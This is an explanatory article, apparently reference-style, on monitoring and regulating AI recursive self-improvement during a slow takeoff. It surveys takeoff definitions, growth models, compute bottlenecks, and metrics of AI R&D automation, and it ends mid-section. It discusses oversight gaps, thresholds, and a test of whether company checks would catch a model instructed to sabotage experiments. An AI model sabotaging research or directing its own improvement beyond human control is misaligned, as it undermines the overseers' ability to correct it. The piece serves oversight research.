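# Monitoring and regulating AI self-improvement during a slow takeoff

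## What recursive self-improvement and a slow takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, and each improved system speeds up the next improvement. It is "full" when no human directs it. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and for most of the time since then it interested philosophers and a small circle of computer scientists. By 2026 the companies that build AI were publishing figures on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development on models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was working towards an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. (Both facts come from the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a report by Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press.)

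Monitoring recursive self-improvement means finding out how far it has gone and how fast it is moving, and regulating it means slowing it down or keeping people in charge of it. Both take time, so if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in an afternoon, no inspector could do anything useful in between. In a slow takeoff, a rise of that size takes months or years and has visible stages, which leaves time to measure and act, though perhaps not much.

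### How a company makes a model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using enormous amounts of text and practice problems, until the program does its tasks well. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

All of this takes compute, or computing power. People measure it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Training compute builds a model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, often on small models, before a company uses them in a full training run. Inference compute runs finished models for customers or the company's own staff. The split matters because an AI system that does research runs on inference compute, so a company can put far more computing power into research without making its training runs any larger.

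Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* describes AI research as painstaking, repetitive work: adjusting the settings that govern training, running thousands of tests, comparing what different models produce, and finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. AI research automation is the share of this work that AI systems do.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed believed that in 2025 companies' best internal models were only about one release ahead of what the public could use, though the gap may have changed since. Even with a gap of one release, most outsiders cannot yet test the model that developers are using to help build the next generation.

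### From Good's machine to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

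The argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything. It is silent on a machine that does a quarter of the research, under supervision, and that is the case a slow takeoff raises. (Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.)

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a "seed AI", a system that starts with modest abilities but can work on its own design. Once the AI has improved one of its components, the quality of that component depends partly on the AI's own ability. Any later improvement to the AI, including one that its programmers make, may therefore let it improve the component again.

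Yudkowsky did not expect this to amount to much at first. He laid out stages:

- The AI does no more than an optimising compiler, a program that tidies other programs without changing what they do.
- The AI can improve a handful of its components, but the total is so small that it serves only to measure progress and does not speed up the work.
- The AI has taken over a significant part of the work, while progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
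- The AI and the programmers make the same kind of improvements, and the programmers are better at it.

He then described the next stages, in which the AI catches up and then pulls ahead, and eventually reaches "open-ended self-improvement", where progress can continue with no programmers at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "crossover" for the point past which a system's own actions mainly drive its improvement.

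In 2002, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own source code. Today's models mostly help their developers write software, run experiments and prepare training data for a successor model. The "self" in self-improvement therefore applies only loosely, since the company's whole operation improves, including its staff and chips. This is one reason people can disagree about whether self-improvement has begun at the same company.

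### Using AI, speeding up because of it, and handing over to it

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for separate things.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's 26% figure describes an advanced case of the same practice. The company says Claude is "leading" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. The figure measures automation and doesn't show whether research is going any faster.

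The acceleration factor measures speed. It is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models, on well-specified tasks, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, an acceleration factor of about two. This factor does not identify what caused the doubling. AI-attributable acceleration is the part that comes from using AI in research, as opposed to more staff, money or compute. Some sceptics replied to METR that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

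It also matters who decides what the next model should be, which experiments to run and when the result is good enough. An AI that designs its successor without human direction makes these decisions itself. Measuring the share of tasks done by AI or the rate of progress will not show whether this has happened.

The share of the work done by AI, the pace of progress, and the degree of human control could vary separately in practice. A laboratory might give nearly all its programming to AI and gain little speed because its experiments are still waiting for chips. It might double its pace while people still make every important decision. In principle, an AI with little compute could even run the whole design process by itself and be slower than a good human team.

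Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguished between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. He considers this the historical norm, since smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened, even with humans, because parents do not design their children's brains to be better than their own.

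Ball reads METR's result as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. The study measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers very often specified them, in pursuit of goals that human managers had set. He adds that Anthropic's software engineering, experiment design and data generation run on inference compute, which every leading laboratory has expanded enormously, so other spending remains a possible cause of the speed-up even if METR is confident that bigger training runs were not. Ball uses the distinction between weak and strong recursion to argue against banning AI-assisted AI research, a conclusion in which his employer has a stake. The distinction is still useful for identifying who is in charge of the research, but it does not indicate how fast or dangerous the progress is. The word "weak" is therefore misleading,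 as Ball half admits, since he thinks weak recursion alone could bring faster gains over the coming year or so than anything seen so far.

Yudkowsky had already distinguished weakly from strongly self-improving processes, but he drew the line elsewhere. In his weak case, the improver stays about as intelligent as it was while its products accumulate and build on one another. Human culture is an example, since knowledge grew enormously while brains stayed the same. In his strong case, the products make the improver itself more intelligent. Iron is weak on both accounts, because better iron does not make a smarter smith. But when a new Claude joins the work of building the next one, part of the improver has become more capable. Ball would call that weak as long as people direct it, while by Yudkowsky's test it looks like an early, human-dominated form of the strong process. Neither is wrong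 about the facts, but they use different tests, so the meaning of "weak recursion" in an argument depends on which test the writer has in mind.

Companies don't use the term "recursive self-improvement" consistently either. According to the Los Angeles Times report, some apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that pursues improvement fully autonomously. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, as quoted in the overview *RSI Is the New AGI*. In September it wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". These statements are consistent only if recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", as quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*.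 Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied the term to models that keep learning after their training ends. That is a different technical problem, since a model could keep learning without helping to build a successor. By June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) was using the term for systems that build, test and improve themselves.

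### What "slow" has meant

"Slow takeoff" has been used even less consistently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to something radically beyond it. According to Kokotajlo's note for the research project AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most people who now worry about oversight have in mind a rise over months or years, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead call a takeoff slow if it takes years or decades, and fast if it takes months, weeks or days.

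In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of calendar time. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He thought that someone would build a very powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one, and that the less powerful system would already transform the economy.

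Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to what the world is used to, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano himself wrote that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky, in a written discussion of the essay, called that phrasing disingenuous. History does favour the order of events Christiano describes, with a slower doubling before a much faster one. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for exceptions, meaning any doubling that lacked an earlier doubling at most four times as long. He found one apparent exception between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, on sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

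Christiano's definition, based on economic growth, and Bostrom's, based on elapsed time, can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose that AI well short of human level spreads through the economy, and world output doubles between 2030 and 2034. In 2035 one company's system reaches human level and three days later is far past it. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition because the four-year doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's because the system went from human level to far past it in days.

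Suppose instead that AI advances from human level to far beyond it over twenty years, but only inside a few laboratories. Law and habit keep it out of the wider economy, and output keeps growing at 3% a year. Then the owners release it, and output doubles in twelve months. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition but fast by Christiano's, because no four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. If the advance took three years instead of twenty, it would be moderate for Bostrom and still slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. This second case is harder for an overseer, because the growth statistics would look normal throughout the period when it was still possible to intervene.

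A third kind of definition is based on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He predicted this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, he gave a takeoff of under a year a probability of about 25%. The probability fell to about 10% when he measured from AI able to do 20% of AI research to AI able to do all of it. He described these probabilities as not robust, but the difference between them reflects his expectation that AI will automate AI research before it automates the economy at large, so anyone monitoring the research gets an earlier start.

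He also thinks "slow" is a misnomer. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares a slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point, but nobody would want to ski down it.

### The parts of an oversight system

Whatever the label, oversight during such a rise needs several parts, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is a signal, a quantity that changes when AI takes over more of the research or when progress speeds up. Anthropic's 26% is one example. Because Anthropic calculated that figure for its own research, someone else has to be able to check it, and an outsider with only public data cannot. This is the case for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and non-public data. Even with extensive access, METR's study of Anthropic drew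 complaints that it lacked rigour, in large part because Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version.

A verified measurement can trigger a safeguard only after people have agreed what reading is too high. A threshold is a stated level of capability, acceleration or compute at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. The duty has to be an action that someone can take, such as tightening security, adding closer human review or pausing. It might also be a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use its new frontier model to make later models more capable. These measures are meant to narrow the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap grows if AI produces more of the research every month while the number of people reading it stays the same.

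A company that waits alone may fall behind competitors that do not. Anthropic has said that it would slow or temporarily pause its development if its global competitors did the same in a "verifiable manner", according to the Los Angeles Times. Verification lets parties that do not trust one another check whether the others are keeping a rule. Without it, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's condition had been met.

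## How the feedback loop works and what sets its speed

Each cycle begins when a company gives its newest model to its own researchers. A researcher picks a question, such as whether a new training method would let a model learn as much with fewer chips. The model writes the code, runs a small experiment, fixes what breaks and reports the results, and it may suggest what to try next. If the change holds up, the company uses it in a full training run. The new model is better partly because of the old one's work, and it can do a little more of the research in the next cycle.

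People's share of AI development work has shrunk in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 they started using coding agents, which are models that write and edit whole files on their own.

People still do most of the choosing. They decide which problems matter, which experiments get scarce chips and whether a result is real, and they step in when the AI goes off track. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), points out that on Anthropic's own chart AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. AI may also take over the choosing, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on Anthropic's comparison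 of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

### A simple growth model

Better AI can do more research, but the easy improvements are found first, which leaves the harder ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Charles Jones developed economists' standard equation for this in 1995 to describe technology in general, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI.

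Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning everything except the chips: training methods, data, the tools around a model. If A doubles, a company can reach the same ability with half the compute. Let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort yields about 1.6 times the progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software is four times as good, the same team produces half the percentage growth it did before.

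While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R and dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Even with full automation, progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β, and it slows down if λ is less than β.

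Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. This is what follows if the first doubling takes six months:

| | λ−β = −0.3 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
| First three doublings together | 22 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| Tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

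The cases end far apart, but after three doublings the fast case leads the slow one by only about half a year. Measurements of AI progress are so noisy that an observer could easily mistake one for the other at that point.

In the fast case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into just under four years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point, presumably as software nears the limit of what a given set of chips can do. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth on course to become infinite in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every point in time.

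### What research effort has bought so far

The ratio λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from historical data, and λ exceeds β exactly when the ratio is above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, and they base their argument on this ratio.

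Eth and Davidson drew mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch's central estimate of the ratio was 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), and 1.6 for the amount of data systems need to learn by trial and error. Eth and Davidson then raised the figure by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4.

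They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the progress that seems due to researchers' ideas may have come from having more chips for experiments. They concluded that accelerating progress was "at least decently likely", without confidence either way. The adjustments up and down rest far more on judgement than on measurement, and a range of 0.5 to 2 gives little indication of whether the true value is above or below 1.

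Progress could still be uncomfortably fast in Eth and Davidson's slower case. The chips that train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems able to replace researchers might be so inefficient that ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts, but their efficiency would improve. Eth and Davidson guess that such a workforce could cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to a month or two. If the doubling time starts at one month and the ratio is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and AI software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year.

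### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days' worth of the work, and the other 10 days go on decisions that only people can make. If the AI works a hundred times faster than people do, the project takes about 11 days. Even if the AI worked infinitely fast, the project would still take 10 days, so the tenth of the work that can't be automated limits the speed-up to tenfold. Eth and Davidson respond that people freed from the other steps could concentrate on the one that remains. That helps if the remaining step is judgement, which a company can spread over more people, but not if it is waiting for chips.

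The same thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose running cost is the combined cost of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. As the cost of that process falls towards zero, the total approaches the cost of the other. Some components also have a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold. The result is a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that later stalls.

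Chips for experiments are the most disputed bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, labour and compute are substitutes and the loop can keep going. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, they are complements, and extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

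Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the second possibility with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on labour L and compute K, the formula gives the pace of progress as (½L^−0.2 + ½K^−0.2)^−5. If K stays at 1, a thousand times as much labour makes progress about 10 times as fast, a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast, and no amount makes it more than 32 times as fast. This is a severe bottleneck by economists' standards, but it would still leave inspectors little time, since at the limit a year's progress at the original pace would take less than two weeks.

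Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of such a formula to data they gathered on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Experts still disagree widely, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that only experiments designed to answer the question would settle it.

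Eth and Davidson think there are ways around a shortage of compute. Better software lets each experiment use less of it, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Cunningham and colleagues, though, cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. Perhaps many good ideas work only with a great deal of training compute, and even a very capable automated laboratory would eventually stop making progress without new chips. But companies may also have found ideas suited to large scales because they were looking for them.

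Training time also slows the loop, because a frontier run can occupy a data centre for months and the new model cannot help with research until the run ends. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a company uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the time each cycle of the loop takes as a pivotal quantity that earlier work neglected. A compulsory waiting period would lengthen that time.

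Some researchers argue that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, the loop also depends on a supply of good examples and practice problems, which AI may or may not be able to make for itself. The supply is best where a computer can check the answer, so Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow, checkable fields such as programming and mathematics before it does so generally. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

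Better models earn more revenue or attract more investment, and the money buys more chips and data, which loosens all these constraints except the human ones. This wider economic loop is slower than the software loop, but a bottleneck that looks permanent with a fixed stock of chips may last only until more chips arrive.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's overall ability. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the return to research (λ/β in the growth model) about 1. At that return, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of software efficiency at least doubles research effort. Based on the past relationship between compute and scores, a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so research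 effort must grow by at least roughly 15% for every point.

The actual productivity gain per point is much harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so on these numbers the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

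This answer is sensitive to the inputs, however. Epoch's Anson Ho has estimated that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, the return to research is about 2 and the requirement drops to about 7% a point, which the 9% exceeds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, the current figure would be about 17%, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been rising. In a research note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

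Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Much of that gap may depend on which productivity estimate one accepts. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures replace Anthropic's fourfold gain in the calculation, the loop is 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Some estimates fall in between. In METR's *Notes*, for example, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code merged per contributor at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

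Naam's best evidence comes from inside OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the other months. On METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, but a gap that large is a good reason not to infer research ability from a benchmark. The OpenAI evidence is stronger against full automation than against a speed-up, because a model that needs five minutes of help can still save its user a day.

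The strongest reply to Naam is that even if his figures are right, they may not last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had, by his account, solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks progress in AI research comes from the same mixture of persistence and easy discoveries. If ability arrives that abruptly, a low score this year is a poor guide to next year's score.

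Naam had also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's November study of Anthropic reported an acceleration, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Later evidence has weakened this part of his case the most, though the study relied on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

AI can accelerate software progress without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Let G be the strength of the feedback loop, with the loop sustaining itself at G = 1. If companies keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate, software progress in the growth model settles at 1/(1−G) times its rate without feedback. Progress is twice as fast at G = 0.5 and two and a half times as fast at 0.6. So a doubling of the kind METR found could come from a loop well short of 1, and Naam could be right about the threshold even if he was wrong about the acceleration.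 Overseers should worry about how much faster the multiplier grows as G approaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds a quarter to the pace, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

### What an overseer should watch

The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to how close the loop is to sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a "recursive reproduction number", which works like the figure epidemiologists use for whether an outbreak will grow. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. An AI developer can cross that line before any acceleration is visible, and can also move very fast without crossing it. An overseer has to measure the parts of the loop separately:

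| Quantity | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Half of the return to research | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year; little is known about compute used to train models since 2024 |
| Growth in research effort, split into staff, experiment compute and inference compute | The other half of the return | Total staff growing 2–3 times a year; almost nothing on spending on inference for research |
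| Extra research effort from each gain in capability | The strength of the feedback, and the least certain link according to Whitfill and Cunningham | Surveys and company reports, from 1.4 to 4 times overall |
| How much of each improvement carries over to the successor | Gains that do not carry over do not compound | No agreed measure |
| Time taken to go round the loop | How often gains can compound | Release dates, which say little about internal use |
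| Steps that AI cannot do, and how well labour replaces compute | Where a speed-up would stall | Inconclusive |

Companies already have most of the missing numbers. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but it has not disclosed the share itself, so nobody outside the company can use it in the equation.

Measuring how well research labour can substitute for compute would take more work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing what they produce, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve very little, compute is the bottleneck, and a large increase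 in AI labour would speed up research less than one would expect from the number of agents.

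## Indicators of how much AI research is done by AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could help an overseer decide which figures to request from a company. Only the companies could collect most of them. Some metrics track how much of the research AI does, or how fast AI is improving. Others concern oversight, such as tests of whether a company's checks would catch a model instructed to sabotage experiments. Chan and colleagues don't think any single metric tracks automation closely, and they recommend reading several together because the metrics have different weaknesses.

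### Research benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the share of tasks that a model completes. MLE-bench takes its tasks from machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench requires a model to reproduce published research papers from scratch. Anyone with access to a model can run these tests, so an overseer doesn't have to rely on the company's reported score. But a company may use unreleased models for its research. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on released models alone, the roughly 1.9-fold acceleration METR found at Anthropic could look like a one-off jump.

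A good benchmark score shows that a model can do well-defined research tasks on its own. Real projects have vaguer goals, take longer and depend on other people's work. Most of the benchmarks test programming and include little on choosing what to study. Answers to public tasks can also leak into training data and inflate the score. Chan and colleagues therefore treat benchmarks as a sign that automation is getting closer, but not as much of a guide to how far off it is.

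Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once AI systems saturate them, meaning that the systems score about as high as the test allows. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, in tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years.

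When a benchmark is saturated, its scores hide how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. Suppose each new model doubles the odds of solving a typical task. One doubling raises a score of 50% to 67%, but it raises 90% only to 95%, and 99% to 99.5%, a difference too small to show up on a test with a hundred tasks. Scores therefore level off while the models improve at a constant rate, and they would also level off if progress were speeding up.

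METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The measure has no top score, but METR needs tasks that models fail in order to estimate it, and has been running short of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide that Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration early in 2026 was real.

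### Compute efficiency and perplexity

Compute efficiency, which the growth model treats as the quality of AI software, measures progress regardless of whether humans or AI produced it. Outsiders can estimate it from published models, though in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much compute their main training runs used. The companies can make better estimates, but measuring it properly may require training extra models that they have no other use for.

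Some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that moved from the first scale to the second would seem to have made its methods about four times as efficient, even if it had no new ideas. An overseer could easily credit automated researchers with a gain that came from using more compute.

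In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that the developer kept out of its training, and a lower score is better. Pachocki expects it to stay informative as benchmarks are replaced. He published OpenAI's own scores on a logarithmic scale, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models.

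Perplexity covers only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and the score depends on the dataset and on how a model splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz raises both objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and OpenAI's graph supports the first. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came out almost three years apart, and in between OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anyone watching only perplexity would have missed nearly all of the progress in that period. Perplexity may still be a good measure of pretraining, at least within one company.

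### Budgets, chips and headcount

The capital share is the fraction of AI research and development spending that goes to compute. If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Finance departments already have the numbers, and Chan and colleagues rate this among the easiest metrics to produce.

Changes in the capital share are hard to interpret. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If AI agents take over much of the programming the next year but the price of compute falls by 40%, the same amount of compute costs $4.8 billion, and the capital share drops to 71% even though automation rose. If prices instead hold and the company spends an extra $10 billion on one training run, the share rises to 90% with no change in who does the research.

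A breakdown of a company's compute by use is helpful because the compute that runs models for its own researchers is close to a direct measure of AI labour. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this with the compute that serves customers, since a growing company needs more of both, whereas automating research raises only the internal part. They also rate the breakdown as highly sensitive because competitors could use it to learn how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it.

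Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's research headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, but headcount is a poor early warning of automation because the company might keep hiring researchers until very late. People may become more valuable shortly before full automation, since the steps they still do would limit the pace of the rest of the research.

### Researchers' time and their own estimates

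Chan and colleagues also propose software that would classify what researchers do on their screens. If people spent less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI agents and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation in practice. Companies would first have to build the software and persuade their staff to accept it. It would still miss thinking done away from a computer, and it would count an hour of difficult review the same as an hour of easy typing.

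It takes much less effort to ask staff how many hours AI saves them per week, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic's fourfold figure for Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both could be true, because a person can produce four times as much while the project waits for something else, but the staff may also have been wrong.

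There is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

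That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR began a larger trial later that year and published early results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many participants were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were likely the tasks where AI helped most, so it decided to redesign the experiment. Relying on such trials is a problem for overseers because they need people who are willing to work without AI, and those people become harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

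The lesson that survey answers can be poorly calibrated has held up better than the estimate of speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, again points to the difficulty of getting calibrated answers, meaning estimates that match the real gains on average. Chan and colleagues note that people may overrate a new tool, then underrate it once they are used to it. A survey that repeats the same questions every quarter might therefore show a falling benefit while the real benefit rises.

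### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's simplest indicator is the share of code accepted (merged) into its main codebase that Claude writes. Anthropic put the share above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

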